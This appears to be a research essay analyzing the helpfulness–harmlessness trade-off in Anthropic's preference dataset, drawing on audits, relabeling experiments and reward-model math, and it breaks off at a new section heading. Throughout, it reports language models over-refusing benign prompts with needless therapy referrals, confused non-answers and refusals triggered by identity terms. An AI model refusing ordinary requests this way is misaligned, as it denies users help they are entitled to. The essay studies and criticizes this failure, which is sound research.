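A very high harmlessness score and a middling helpfulness score are consistent with a conflict in which extreme harmlessness reduces helpfulness, but they don't show that harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness score. Bai and colleagues thought harmlessness was easier to learn, since declining takes less skill than writing a useful answer.

The two upper tails may also represent different standards. In the full dataset, nearly all the red-team replies came from the weakest source, while most of the helpfulness replies came from improved models. If the data at this earlier stage had a similar mix, the assistant could outscore most of the red-team replies without being unusually good.

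The therapy replies seem to result more from the data than from a real conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user complains about a canceled train, few people would call a sympathetic reply with the next departure time more harmful than advice to see a therapist. But training on the red-team data rewarded the model for backing away from sensitive subjects, and the helpfulness data probably had few conversations that showed when it shouldn't.

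A real conflict could still explain some of the caution. An assistant often can't tell which unhappy user is in danger, so a developer who wants to miss no one in danger has to accept some needless referrals. Both explanations predict trouble on borderline prompts, and none of the comparisons on those prompts had labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

Bai and colleagues partly repaired the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. If the assistant had been on the frontier, where helpfulness can rise only if harmlessness falls, this change should have made it less harmless. They don't report directly measuring whether it did. They did check how often a later assistant assigned a higher probability to the better of two held-out replies. Its accuracy on harmlessness comparisons did not seem to improve during training, and they suspected this was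 because they had used so many helpfulness prompts. A real trade-off could explain that result, but an assistant trained less on red-team prompts would also improve less on them.

Human judgments were also mixed. Crowdworkers who rated only helpfulness preferred assistants trained only for helpfulness to those trained for both objectives, but the helpful-only assistants were far easier to red-team. The crowdworkers' preference is probably the paper's most direct evidence that training for harmlessness reduced helpfulness, because it came from people rather than reward models.

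But the ranking seems to depend on the prompts. Anthropic also hired professional writers to compose good conversations and asked crowdworkers to compare the writers' replies with the assistants'. The crowdworkers preferred the assistant trained for both objectives to the writers 56% of the time, and the helpful-only assistant 51% of the time. Bai and colleagues attributed the reversal to the writers' prompts, which differed from the conversations crowdworkers usually had. The gap is small, but it is hard to treat the loss of helpfulness as a fixed property of the two objectives if different prompts can reverse it.

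### The "hostage negotiator"

Bai and colleagues considered collecting more harmlessness data with higher-scoring replies, since the assistant's replies already scored higher than those in the existing data. They saw that there might be nothing better to collect, because if a bare refusal is the least harmful reply possible, it's easy to learn and hard to improve on.

Anthropic's researchers were more interested in a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that would talk users out of harmful requests. In their data, such a reply could win on the first turn of a conversation if one of the two answers happened to be good. But the conversation then continued from the more harmful reply, so by the third or fourth turn the assistant had often gone along with the user, and the best available reply was a late attempt to back out.

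Another obstacle is that workers were asked to pick the *more harmful* reply. Suppose one reply to a burglar is "I can't answer that" and the other, like a negotiator's, explains the risk to the people in the house and asks what has gone wrong in the user's life. Workers have little reason to pick either, since neither helps with the burglary. They might even pick the longer one because it discusses the crime. Labeling more conversations this way would not reliably teach a model to prefer the negotiator's reply. Anthropic's plan to have workers choose the best reply instead would help, because "best" includes being useful.

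Helpfulness and harmlessness can look more opposed when the data leave out the best compromise. If the only choices are a burglary plan and a flat refusal, the more helpful reply is the more harmful one. If a third reply refuses the plan but offers the user real help, a helpfulness labeler might prefer it to the flat refusal while a harmlessness labeler has no objection. Some conflict would remain, since the user asked for a plan and didn't get one, but comparisons that leave out good refusals will tend to exaggerate it.

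### The summarization control

The strongest evidence that unmatched prompts can't be the whole explanation comes from a dataset that Stiennon and colleagues published in 2020. Its labels record which of two summaries people preferred. Bai and colleagues rewrote each item as a short conversation in which the user asks for a summary of an article and the assistant provides one. They then trained reward models on their own comparisons, on the summary comparisons, or on both.

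The summary data differed from Anthropic's in its prompts, its labelers, the question the labelers answered, and the models that wrote the responses. Large reward models trained on both datasets still performed as well on each as models trained on that dataset alone, which suggests that such a mismatch is not enough to cause interference. Bai and colleagues called the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness "relatively unique".

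Their work on programming supports the same conclusion. They gave the usual helpfulness and harmlessness training, which included almost no code, to models already trained on Python. The larger models became modestly better at a standard programming test, although smaller ones became worse.

The summarization result deserves some weight, but it isn't quite a control for the scores below chance. Those scores came from models trained on only one kind of data, whereas the summarization data did no damage in models trained on a mix. Large reward models also lost little when trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data, so the summarization data looks less exceptional in that comparison.

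There is also a reason to expect summaries to mix easily. A mismatch between datasets misleads a reward model when some feature of the answers is rewarded in one dataset and penalized in the other. Let f be how much more evasive one answer is than the other, and suppose that the model's score gap is simply w · f. On benign prompts the best w is negative, and on red-team prompts it is positive, so no single value of w works for both. A model that can also detect the type of prompt, t, with t = 0 for benign and t = 1 for red-team, can use

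score gap = (w₀ + w₁t) · f,

with w₀ negative and w₀ + w₁ positive. The conflict between the datasets then disappears from its accuracy. In the summary data, both answers attempt the summary, so f is close to zero on nearly every pair and the labels hardly affect w. The datasets can differ in many other ways without getting in each other's way.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers in Anthropic's dataset. They had a language model describe each difference, then estimated its effect on an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting, instead of answering directly, lowered that chance by 14 percentage points, as did engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing it. These are correlations, but they suggest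 that whether holding back helps or hurts an answer depends on the prompt.

Such a feature can be hard to detect in an average over the whole dataset. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that refusal does little to distinguish chosen from rejected answers in Anthropic's data, and concludes that refusal alone doesn't introduce a strong bias. But if refusals tend to be chosen on red-team prompts and rejected on benign ones, the two effects largely cancel. A reward model trained on only one kind of prompt would still learn a strong bias.

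One of Anthropic's test cases suggests how strongly a reward model can penalize declining to answer a benign prompt. A user asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other reply gives a detailed explanation with subtle errors. Anthropic's researchers considered the honest reply better, but their reward models, including one trained on both kinds of comparison, scored the detailed one much higher. People wrote both replies, so the replies may have been unlike anything in the training data.

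The reversal in how labelers treat evasiveness could also reflect a real conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Labelers might penalize evasive answers whenever they are asked about helpfulness and reward them whenever they are asked about harm, whatever the prompt. But Anthropic's comparisons also fit the possibility that the prompt matters more than the question, in which case labelers would favor refusing a burglar whichever question they were asked.

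## The McGill and Mila audit of the dataset

A reward model's accuracy does not measure how good the chosen answers were. Chehbouni and colleagues, at McGill University and the Mila institute, read about 4,200 answers labeled the less harmful of two in Anthropic's dataset, and presented their audit in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They also trained three language models on the dataset and surveyed papers that cite it. In their view, researchers too often treat the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness as an unavoidable result of making models safe, when oversimplified objectives and low-quality data may be causing it. Their reading of the answers supports that view better than their training runs do.

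### Prompts with little in common

Both halves include back-and-forth with the assistant. Otherwise, conversations in the helpful half focus on cooking, history and holidays, while those in the red-team half cover digital piracy, relationships and alcohol. Typical words in the helpful half include "oregano" and "squash", while those in the red-team half include slurs and crime terms. Chehbouni and colleagues fitted a separate topic model to each half. Because each model has its own boundaries between topics, the halves may look a little more distinct than they are.

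Many people ask about relationships and alcohol for harmless reasons. If those subjects come up mostly in the red-team half, a model trains on few examples in which a direct answer about them is preferred.

Words that name groups of people are also unevenly split between the two halves. The researchers counted how often 50 identity terms, taken from earlier work on bias in text classifiers, appeared in each half. "Old", "young" and "American" were more common in the helpful half, and "Muslim" and "Jewish" in the red-team half. When a model is trained on both halves, the word "Muslim" therefore appears disproportionately often in prompts where somebody is trying to provoke the model.

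Some of the red-team prompts are benign. The researchers sorted the prompts into ten clusters and labeled one "irrelevant". It includes a question about the noises dinosaurs made, but also a joke that mocks a Hispanic accent, so not every prompt in it is benign. The benign ones are interesting because the dataset has no other benign prompts with a harmlessness label. The audit gives no count of them, and there are probably too few to measure a conflict rate.

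### What the winning answers looked like

Chehbouni and colleagues read 400 conversations to develop a set of categories, then sorted a random tenth of the 42,000 red-team conversations into those categories. They used the version of each conversation with the less harmful answer.

| Category | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | The assistant declines for safety reasons, or explains the harm and offers advice |
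| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Nonsense, repetition of the question, failure to understand, requests for more information |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Answers that go along with the request, or hateful opinions |

A bare refusal counts as acceptable if the assistant gives it for safety reasons, so the "hostage negotiator" replies that Anthropic hoped for must make up less than 11.8% of the winners, and perhaps far less.

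With 4,200 conversations, the sampling error on that figure is only about one percentage point. Judgment is a bigger source of error, because the annotators were the researchers themselves and only one of them read each conversation. As a check, they annotated 400 conversations a second time and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.50. Given how common each category was, two readers would agree on about 40% of conversations by chance, so a kappa of 0.50 means that they agreed on roughly 70%. They disagreed, for example, about a lukewarm reply on the Black Lives Matter movement, which one found harmful and the other acceptable. The totals hardly moved, however. Unhelpful answers numbered 184 in one reading and 183 in the other. (The second reading's published totals add up to 413 instead of 400, so at least one of them must be a misprint.)

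The categories are debatable in borderline cases. Asking for more information counts as a failure, but "why do you want to know?" can be a sensible response to an alarming question. The scheme also has no obvious category for a good answer to the dinosaur question. Because each conversation continued from the more harmful reply, an annotator might count a conversation as harmful for something the assistant wrote two turns earlier, even if the assistant tried to back out in its final reply.

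These problems could shift the shares by several percentage points, but they are unlikely to turn 12% into a majority. The researchers' standard was also possible to meet, since they applied the same scheme to the 58 harmlessness items in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and judged 62% of them acceptable.

### How "less harmful" can teach a model to fail

In one conversation from the audit, a user who claims to be a detective wants to frame a homeless man for murder. One reply suggests also accusing the man of an earlier killing. The other asks whether the detective has any homeless friends he could choose instead. The second reply is the "harmless" one in the dataset. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice" because the worker could only pick between two bad replies.

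A comparison label is still accurate in such a case, because it only ranks one reply above another. The problem is the missing comparisons. Suppose a red-team dataset has 100 comparisons. In 45 of them a confused answer beats a harmful one, in 10 a proper refusal beats a harmful one, and in 45 one harmful answer beats another. A reward model will learn to score confused answers and proper refusals above harmful ones. But no comparison puts a confused answer beside a proper refusal, so the model can't learn from the labels which of those is better. An assistant trained against its scores can do well with either, and "I don't understand the question" is easier because it fits every prompt.

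We can't tell from the audit how close the real dataset comes to this, because the researchers annotated only the winning answers. Some of the losing answers may have been confused too, whether they lost to other confused answers or to proper refusals.

Developers often make the problem worse by training the model to imitate the chosen answers before using the comparisons, as Chehbouni and colleagues did. The model then learns to copy even answers that were chosen only because they were less harmful than the alternative. Red-team comparisons make up about 26% of the full dataset, so if the audit's shares hold throughout them, roughly 12% of all the answers a model imitates are failures and another 12% are harmful.

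### What the trained models refused

Chehbouni and colleagues chose three older models, GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, because none had gone through much safety training. Any refusals would then come mostly from Anthropic's data. After the imitation step they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. In effect, DPO puts

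r(x, A) = β · log(p(A | x) / p₀(A | x))

into the Bradley-Terry formula, where p is the probability the assistant gives to answer A, p₀ is the probability it gave before DPO, and β was 0.1. Training makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

Each model went through this training three times: on the helpful half alone, on the full dataset, and on a version that left out every comparison whose prompt contained one of the 50 identity terms. The researchers then gave each trained model the 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts of XSTest, sampled 25 answers to each prompt, and searched the answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry".

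| Model | Training data | Refusals, safe prompts | Refusals, unsafe prompts | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful only | 0.10% | 0.08% | – |
| | Full | 33.74% | 61.24% | 0.71 |
| | Filtered | 23.18% | 49.18% | 0.71 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful only | 0.08% | 1.40% | – |
| | Full | 16.00% | 44.24% | 0.85 |
| | Filtered | 17.17% | 39.34% | 0.68 |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful only | 0.13% | 0.98% | – |
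| | Full | 25.95% | 62.54% | 0.96 |
| | Filtered | 21.41% | 59.30% | 1.03 |

Adding the red-team half raised GPT-2's refusal rate on unsafe prompts from almost nothing to 61%, and on safe prompts to 34%. Many of these "refusals" have little to do with safety, though the figures look like a trade-off. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the fully trained GPT-2's outputs, compared with 0.1% for the helpful-only version, and the researchers noticed many replies like "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking". The helpful-only Pythia answered a question about how to terminate a contract, while the fully trained version responded with a claim not to understand and a request to rephrase.

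A phrase search counts such a reply as a mistake on a safe prompt and as a success on an unsafe one, so it can overstate both the harm and the benefit of the red-team data. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), which combined a phrase search with a small language model as judge, gives an idea of how large this kind of error can be. A later check suggested that 36.5% of its nearly 219,000 supposed refusals were probably not genuine. The correction lowered the average estimated loss from safety training only from 7.3 to 6.2 points, but for one model with 1.9 billion parameters the estimate fell from 20.5 points to 1.9. The audit also used small models, which are the hardest to score this way when they ramble.

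The red-team data did reduce harmful output. A separate test gave each model 25 attempts at responding to each of a set of toxic opening sentences. The fully trained GPT-2 produced toxic text at least once for 16% of the openings, compared with 54% for the helpful-only version. But a model that says it doesn't understand will also do well on this test.

### Did identity terms cause the refusals?

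Chehbouni and colleagues suspected that models were learning to link certain groups with harm. Their most direct evidence comes from XSTest questions about discrimination, into which they swapped each of the 50 identity terms. Half of these questions are safe, because the discrimination they describe is absurd. The fully trained GPT-2 refused 92% of the safe questions when they named African Americans and 88% when they used the word "hispanic", but only 30% with "young" and 20% with "older".

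Here the prompts are identical except for the group they name, so the group term must account for the difference. Whether Anthropic's data taught the model to react this way is less clear. GPT-2 had already been trained on a great deal of web text, and what it learned there may lead it to treat a question about mistreating African Americans as more alarming than the same question about older people.

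Filtering the dataset lowered refusals of safe questions for almost every identity term, as the researchers had predicted. But the filter removed only 6,724 of 160,800 comparisons, or about 4%, and GPT-2 refused less often on nearly everything, with refusals falling by 11 points on safe prompts and 12 points on unsafe ones.

The last column of the table separates a change in willingness from a change in judgment. It uses a measure from signal detection theory,

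d′ = z(refusal rate on unsafe prompts) − z(refusal rate on safe prompts),

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that can't tell safe from unsafe prompts scores 0, and a model that merely refuses less across the board keeps the same d′. (With the helpful-only models, refusals are too rare for the measure to mean much.) Filtering left GPT-2 at 0.71. Pythia got worse and OPT slightly better, so there is no consistent sign that removing identity terms helped models judge prompts.

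Filtering almost certainly also reduced GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts that weren't about identity. Only 25 of the 250 safe XSTest prompts belong to the type the researchers used for their identity test. Even if filtering had cut refusals of those 25 from 100% to zero, the overall rate would have dropped by only 10 points, and it dropped by 10.6. One explanation is that the filter removed red-team comparisons, and a model trained on fewer of them refuses less. Removing 6,724 comparisons at random from the same halves, in the same proportions, would have tested this, but the audit has no such control. Its results table also gives a single rate per model, with no spread across repeated runs.

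A better test would change the refusals and keep the prompts the same. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) does this for words like "kill" and "steal". Every version of its training data contains the same 256 harmful requests, but each version includes explicit refusals only in the answers to requests that contain one chosen word. The same design would work for identity terms.

### Later evidence on groups and refusals

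Research since the audit makes the link between identity terms and harm more plausible, though none of it traces the link to Anthropic's dataset. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score thousands of possible answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. "Black people" ranked around 200th among more than 7,000 items in an online poll of human users, but around 6,600th on average in the models. In one model, "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring short answers both for the greatest thing ever and for the worst. If the model only associated the group with bad things, the word would score highly as an answer to the second question. The low scores on both suggest that the model penalizes any mention of the group, and Christian and colleagues think harmlessness training may be responsible.

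Larger assistants also treat groups differently. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, adapted 800 hateful requests from an existing dataset by replacing the target with each of 41 groups. Among religions, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B all refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Every request deserved a refusal, so the models erred by complying, the opposite of the errors in the audit, and gave some groups less protection. A model that relied partly on the name of the group to decide whether a request was hateful would make both kinds of error.

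Chehbouni and colleagues also suggested that models overfit to particular keywords, but that may be too simple. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) covers requests from people defending computer systems, who routinely use alarming vocabulary in their work. A classifier given only whether a request contained offensive-security terms or a claim of authorization predicted refusals barely better than chance (0.57, where 0.5 is chance), while one given a numerical representation of the whole prompt predicted them well. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) supports a similar conclusion. Researchers removed the explicitly harmful words from harmful training prompts, leaving ordinary wording. In the models' internal representations, the benign requests that models wrongly reject were closer to this wording than the benign requests they accept. Models seem to refuse requests that resemble their harmful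 training prompts, and a group's name can be one part of that resemblance.

Better answers alone wouldn't solve this. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), the training data paired toxic prompts with proper, safe refusals, so confused answers were not the problem. The models still rejected more than 20% of prompts that only looked toxic, and in the early and middle phases of training they refused about 10% of normal ones. If the red-team half had contained only excellent refusals, models trained on it might have sounded less confused, but they would probably still have refused too much. The data would also have needed borderline prompts for which the preferred response was a direct answer.

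Movva and colleagues' analysis, which did not start from categories of their own, is the closest thing to a second audit. In Anthropic's data, they found that 23% of pairs differed in whether an answer deflected or expressed uncertainty, and they found much the same difference when they used another model to represent the text. When they let the effect of each difference depend on the prompt, their score for predicting labels rose from 0.647 to 0.674 on Anthropic's dataset, compared with an average rise from 0.717 to 0.726 across seven datasets. The standard for a good answer depends unusually strongly on the prompt in Anthropic's dataset, as expected if labelers prefer confused answers on red-team prompts but not on ordinary ones.

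### How other papers describe the trade-off

Chehbouni and colleagues searched 100 of the most relevant papers citing Anthropic's work, as ranked by Google Scholar, for terms such as "trade-off", "tax" and "competing objectives". Half mentioned the trade-off or an "alignment tax", typically as a drawback of safety in general rather than a possible result of poor data or crude objectives.

Few of these authors could have checked this, because only 16 papers in the audit's list used the dataset, and half of those used it only to compare training algorithms. About 50 papers mentioned a trade-off or a tax, so more than 30 of them must have done so without using the data.

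The count is rough because "alignment tax" often refers to a loss of general ability, such as worse performance on exams or coding, rather than a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Chehbouni and colleagues also overstate the contrast with the original paper. They write that it presented the trade-off as a limitation of the dataset, but Anthropic's researchers blamed their data collection for only part of the tension.

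## The Berkeley and MIT experiment that relabeled half the dataset

Chehbouni and colleagues examined the answers in Anthropic's dataset without changing its labels. Earlier, Siththaranjan and colleagues, two of them at the University of California, Berkeley, and one at MIT, had changed half the labels but kept the answers. Their paper, posted in December 2023, was meant to study hidden context, which is information that affects a label but isn't given to the reward model. They changed the labels because reward models could otherwise infer the labeling objective from the prompt and judge answers accordingly.

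The researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons under the opposite objective, so each type of prompt had some labels for helpfulness and some for harmlessness.

| | Helpfulness labels | Harmlessness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts | Half, from people | Half, from GPT-3.5 |
| Red-team prompts | Half, from GPT-3.5 | Half, from people |

The prompt no longer predicts the objective, which removes the main confound in Anthropic's design but introduces a smaller one. People supplied the labels where prompt and objective match, and GPT-3.5 supplied the rest. If helpfulness labels look different on red-team prompts, either the prompts or the labeler could be the reason. Having GPT-3.5 label every pair under both objectives would have avoided this, at roughly four times the labeling cost.

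### How a reward model averages over what it can't see

In the researchers' opening example of hidden context, a company asks customers whether its college admissions chatbot should mention a federal grant for low-income students. Most of the customers are well off and would rather read about something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. The reward model had no access to the labelers' income, which decided the outcome.

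An answer *a* has a value u(a, z) that depends on the hidden context z, and a labeler in context z picks the answer with the higher value. The training data show only p(a, b), the share of labels that favor *a* over *b* across all contexts. In the relabeled dataset, z is the labeling objective, and each objective applies half the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard training then ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from the theory of voting. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of beating an answer drawn at random. The proof starts from a property of the best-fitting scores. Leaving aside a small term that keeps the scores from growing too large, they satisfy, for every answer a,

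Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c), with both sums over all the other answers c.

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for *a*, and the right side is the number in the data. Since the left side rises with r(a), answers that win more often get higher scores.

The paper gives a case with three answers, A, B and C, in which this goes wrong. The entries are the values that three groups of labelers put on each answer.

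| Share of labelers | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

A has by far the highest average value, and 60% of labelers prefer it to B and to C. Yet the reward model scores B highest, because B beats the weak answer C 90% of the time. (The Borda counts include a half-win for each answer against itself, so B's is (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.9) / 3.) Comparisons record only which answer won, so the large gap that 60% of labelers saw between A and the others counts the same as a small one.

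The theorem assumes that data is unlimited and that all answers are compared with each other equally often. In Anthropic's dataset, a prompt usually has only two answers, and with two answers the Borda count is a majority vote. Suppose 80% of helpfulness labels favor a burglary plan over a refusal, and 70% of harmlessness labels favor the refusal. The plan wins (80 + 30) / 2 = 55% of the mixed labels and gets the higher score because the helpfulness labels are more consistent. The severity of the harm doesn't affect the result.

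Hidden context is less damaging when it only adds the same kind of random error to every answer. The researchers show that the reward model then still ranks answers by their average value. A conflict between objectives is more damaging because it systematically raises the value of some answers and lowers that of others.

### Measuring the hidden part

To detect hidden context, the researchers trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and

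P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If labels for answers of some kind keep contradicting each other, the model can fit them by widening the distributions. A second, categorical version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores and makes no assumption about the shape.

They then calculated the explained variance,

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average of s²),

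which is the share of the variation in scores that the visible text accounts for. The rest, 1 − r², is the part they attribute to hidden context. The table gives it for models trained on each set of labels, together with two tests of ordinary single-score reward models.

| Labels used in training | r², normal version | r², categorical version | Accuracy on human helpfulness labels | Adversarial prompts where the harmful answer scored higher |
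|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 | 68.2% | 25.1% |

In both versions, the model trained on both sets of labels has the lowest r², as expected if the objectives conflict, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the version. In the normal version, the unexplained share is 11% and 23% for the models trained on one set of labels and 47% for the model trained on both. In the categorical version, the shares are 37% and 47% for the models trained on one set and 59% for the model trained on both. Even a single objective leaves much unexplained, because labelers differ and make mistakes, so only the increase could be evidence of a conflict.

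There is also a mathematical reason not to read r² as a conflict rate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar noted that, for reward models in general, adding the same number of points to every answer to a prompt doesn't change the model's fit. But it does change r², because Var(μ) covers answers to different prompts. If Var(μ) and the average s² are both 1, r² is 0.5. Independent prompt-level shifts with a variance of 2 would raise it to 0.75 without changing any predictions. Comparing models trained in the same way is still reasonable, since they probably handle these shifts similarly, but the absolute values don't mean much.

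In a talk about the work, *Preference Learning in Alignment* (2023), Hadfield-Menell said the method's main use is detection and that wide ranges are a signal to look at the data more carefully. Detection is a more modest goal than measuring a conflict, and r² is better suited to it.

The paper doesn't report r² for a model trained on both halves with the original labels, which would be the most useful number for this question. If separate prompts conceal the conflict, that r² should be close to the single-objective values and should fall after relabeling. The paper's evidence for concealment is instead a short description in an appendix. The description is still fairly convincing, since the researchers wanted the conflict to appear and relabeled half the data because it didn't. It also fits Anthropic's own finding that, after seeing ten red-team examples, a simple detector could separate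 the two kinds of prompt well.

### Where the conflict appeared

The single-score models were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. For the adversarial test, the researchers took prompts that others had written to get past the safety training of ChatGPT and Claude. They kept the 187 prompts that one assistant had answered safely and the other harmfully, then checked which answer each reward model scored higher.

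These percentages allow a rough estimate of how often the two objectives favor different answers when the prompts and answers are identical. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful answer in 98 pairs and the harmlessness model did so in 7, so the two models disagreed on between 91 and 105 pairs, or 49% to 56%.

That is a lot of conflict, but it should be greatest in this data, because the prompts came from people trying to break the assistants' safety training and every pair contained a safe answer and a harmful one. The estimate also has no noise baseline, which matters because two helpfulness models trained separately would disagree on some pairs too.

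Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the helpfulness model's result by saying that the harmful answers are generally more "helpful". Their figure of 98 out of 187 doesn't support this very well, because it is about what chance would give. Perhaps helpfulness labels often favor a polite refusal of a harmful request, as Anthropic's instructions recommended. Or perhaps adversarial prompts are so unlike the training data that the model's output was mostly random.

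There is much less sign of a conflict on benign prompts. Adding harmlessness labels lowered helpfulness accuracy by only 4.4 points, from 72.6% to 68.2%. That is about the loss we would expect if harmlessness labels on benign prompts were close to random because neither answer is harmful. An answer that wins 75% of the helpfulness labels would then win (75 + 50) / 2 = 62.5% of the mixed labels, which is still a majority but a smaller one that is harder to learn from limited data. If harmlessness labels had regularly favored the less helpful answer, many pairs would have become ties or reversed, and the loss should have been larger.

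Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. They scored each answer by the first percentile of its score distribution instead of the average, which penalizes answers whose value is uncertain. With the categorical model, this cut the share of adversarial prompts on which the harmful answer scored higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, and helpfulness accuracy stayed at 66.2%. Because the penalty changed many rankings on the adversarial prompts without lowering overall accuracy on the benign ones, the uncertainty that affected rankings seems to be concentrated where a safe answer competes with a harmful one. With the normal-distribution model, the share fell from 30.5% to 20.3%, and helpfulness accuracy dropped by 2 points.

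No other group has reproduced these results from scratch. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) print the same accuracy figures, but they built on the Berkeley and MIT team's released reward model, refitting only its last layer to produce many alternative scoring rules. The average of those rules favored the harmful answer on 17.6% of the adversarial prompts, compared with 25.1% for the original model. If that difference holds up, the combined model already contained some of the information needed to tell the objectives apart.

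### The harmlessness model at chance

A model trained on harmlessness labels got 49.5% of the helpfulness comparisons right, which is about chance. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, such models scored far below chance. One possible explanation is that the new model's training data included benign prompts with harmlessness labels, from which it could learn that evading a question about bread is no safer than answering with a recipe.

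The paper never says outright that the model had seen relabeled benign prompts. The main text describes the training set as "just the harmless-labeled data", which after relabeling would include benign prompts. The appendix speaks of the harmlessness "subset", which could also mean Anthropic's original red-team half. Two other details favor the first reading. One is that half of the comparisons reportedly carry each kind of label. Relabeling a random half of any dataset produces that split, whereas only about a quarter of the labels in Anthropic's full dataset concern harm. (This isn't decisive, because Anthropic's base comparisons were split almost evenly to begin with.) The other is that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, who later used the relabeled data, say its helpful prompts were scored for harmlessness too. So the model probably did see relabeled benign prompts. Its score of 49.5% can't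 be used as evidence either way, because it is the result that needs explaining.

If so, the difference from 2022 suggests that much of the below-chance result came from the way Anthropic paired prompts with questions. The error model applied above to the 2022 results, in which accuracy equals 0.5 − 0.255(c − s), gives a c − s of about 0.02 for a score of 49.5%. This would mean that, on ordinary requests, the less harmful answer was less helpful almost exactly as often as it was more helpful.

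That calculation assumes the model learned harmlessness perfectly. If GPT-3.5's harm labels on benign prompts were mostly noise, the model would have learned nothing from them and would still score 50% by guessing. The score would then be weak evidence about whether people see a conflict on such prompts. Either way, the rule "evasive is better" no longer carried over to ordinary requests.

The comparison with 2022 isn't controlled, though. Anthropic used its own models and human labels, while the Berkeley and MIT team used Llama 2 and took half its labels from GPT-3.5. A proper control would train the same Llama model on the original red-team half and test it on the same helpfulness comparisons. The researchers trained models on the original labels before deciding to relabel, but they didn't publish those models' accuracies.

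### How far to trust GPT-3.5's labels

GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels 63% of the time, as often as Anthropic's own staff did, so it was roughly as good a substitute as another person. But the researchers could check this only where human labels existed, for helpfulness on benign prompts and harmlessness on red-team prompts. The experiment depends on GPT-3.5's labels for harmlessness on benign prompts and helpfulness on red-team prompts, which nobody compared with human judgments.

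The instructions to GPT-3.5 may also have shifted the labels. The researchers adapted them from Anthropic's, with two consequential differences:

- The helpfulness instructions ask for honesty, warn against invented facts and say the assistant should be polite. They leave out Anthropic's guidance to refuse highly inappropriate requests. Without it, GPT-3.5 may have favored compliance with red-team prompts more often than Anthropic's workers would have, which would exaggerate the conflict.
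- The harmfulness instructions list "inappropriate and unhelpful" responses among the examples of harm. In Anthropic's version, a similar phrase described what workers should try to provoke. Here it is part of the standard for judging, so GPT-3.5 might mark a useless answer as the more harmful one. That would pull the two kinds of label together and hide some of the conflict.

GPT-3.5's own safety training could also lead it to rate refusals as more helpful than a person would. These influences don't all work in the same direction, and the paper gives no basis for working out their net effect.

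The paper reports the 37% noise baseline but not the conflict rate for each type of prompt, which the researchers could have roughly estimated. Every relabeled pair already had a human label under the original objective, so they could have counted how often the old and new labels differed. Any excess over the baseline would have given the estimate, though differences between GPT-3.5's instructions and Anthropic's would have affected it.

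### Whether relabeling creates the conflict

Some experiments create a conflict by the way they select pairs. In *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2024) kept only pairs on which a helpfulness score and an honesty score favored different answers. A standard reward model trained on a mixture of both preferences necessarily averaged 50% accuracy, because any choice that was right for one preference was wrong for the other. This result reflects the filter and does not show how often helpfulness and honesty conflict in general.

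Random relabeling keeps every kind of pair in its original proportion and changes only the question used to label them. It matters whether anyone would ask the new question, and for red-team prompts someone would. A burglar wants the more useful of two answers about locks, so a label recording that choice describes a real preference, whether or not a developer should act on it.

Asking which of two bread recipes is more harmful is much more artificial. GPT-3.5 had to choose A or B, and if neither recipe is harmful, its choice is arbitrary. Kobalczyk and colleagues calculate that two unrelated scores rank half of all pairs differently, so arbitrary labels look like a great deal of conflict unless there is a baseline. Arbitrary labels also lower r² because nothing in the text explains them, so questions with no good answer probably account for some of the low r² for the combined labels. If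 the harmlessness model did train on relabeled benign prompts, its training set would contain the same arbitrary labels, which could help explain why its r² is lower than the helpfulness model's.

The combined model's difficulty is also artificial because the researchers relabeled the data "to emphasize the effect of hidden context" and deliberately withheld the objective from the model. A developer who has asked labelers two separate questions knows which question each label answers and can tell the reward model. The model can then give the same answer two scores instead of averaging them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar later used the relabeled data this way.

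## The Cambridge experiment that varied the link between prompt and objective

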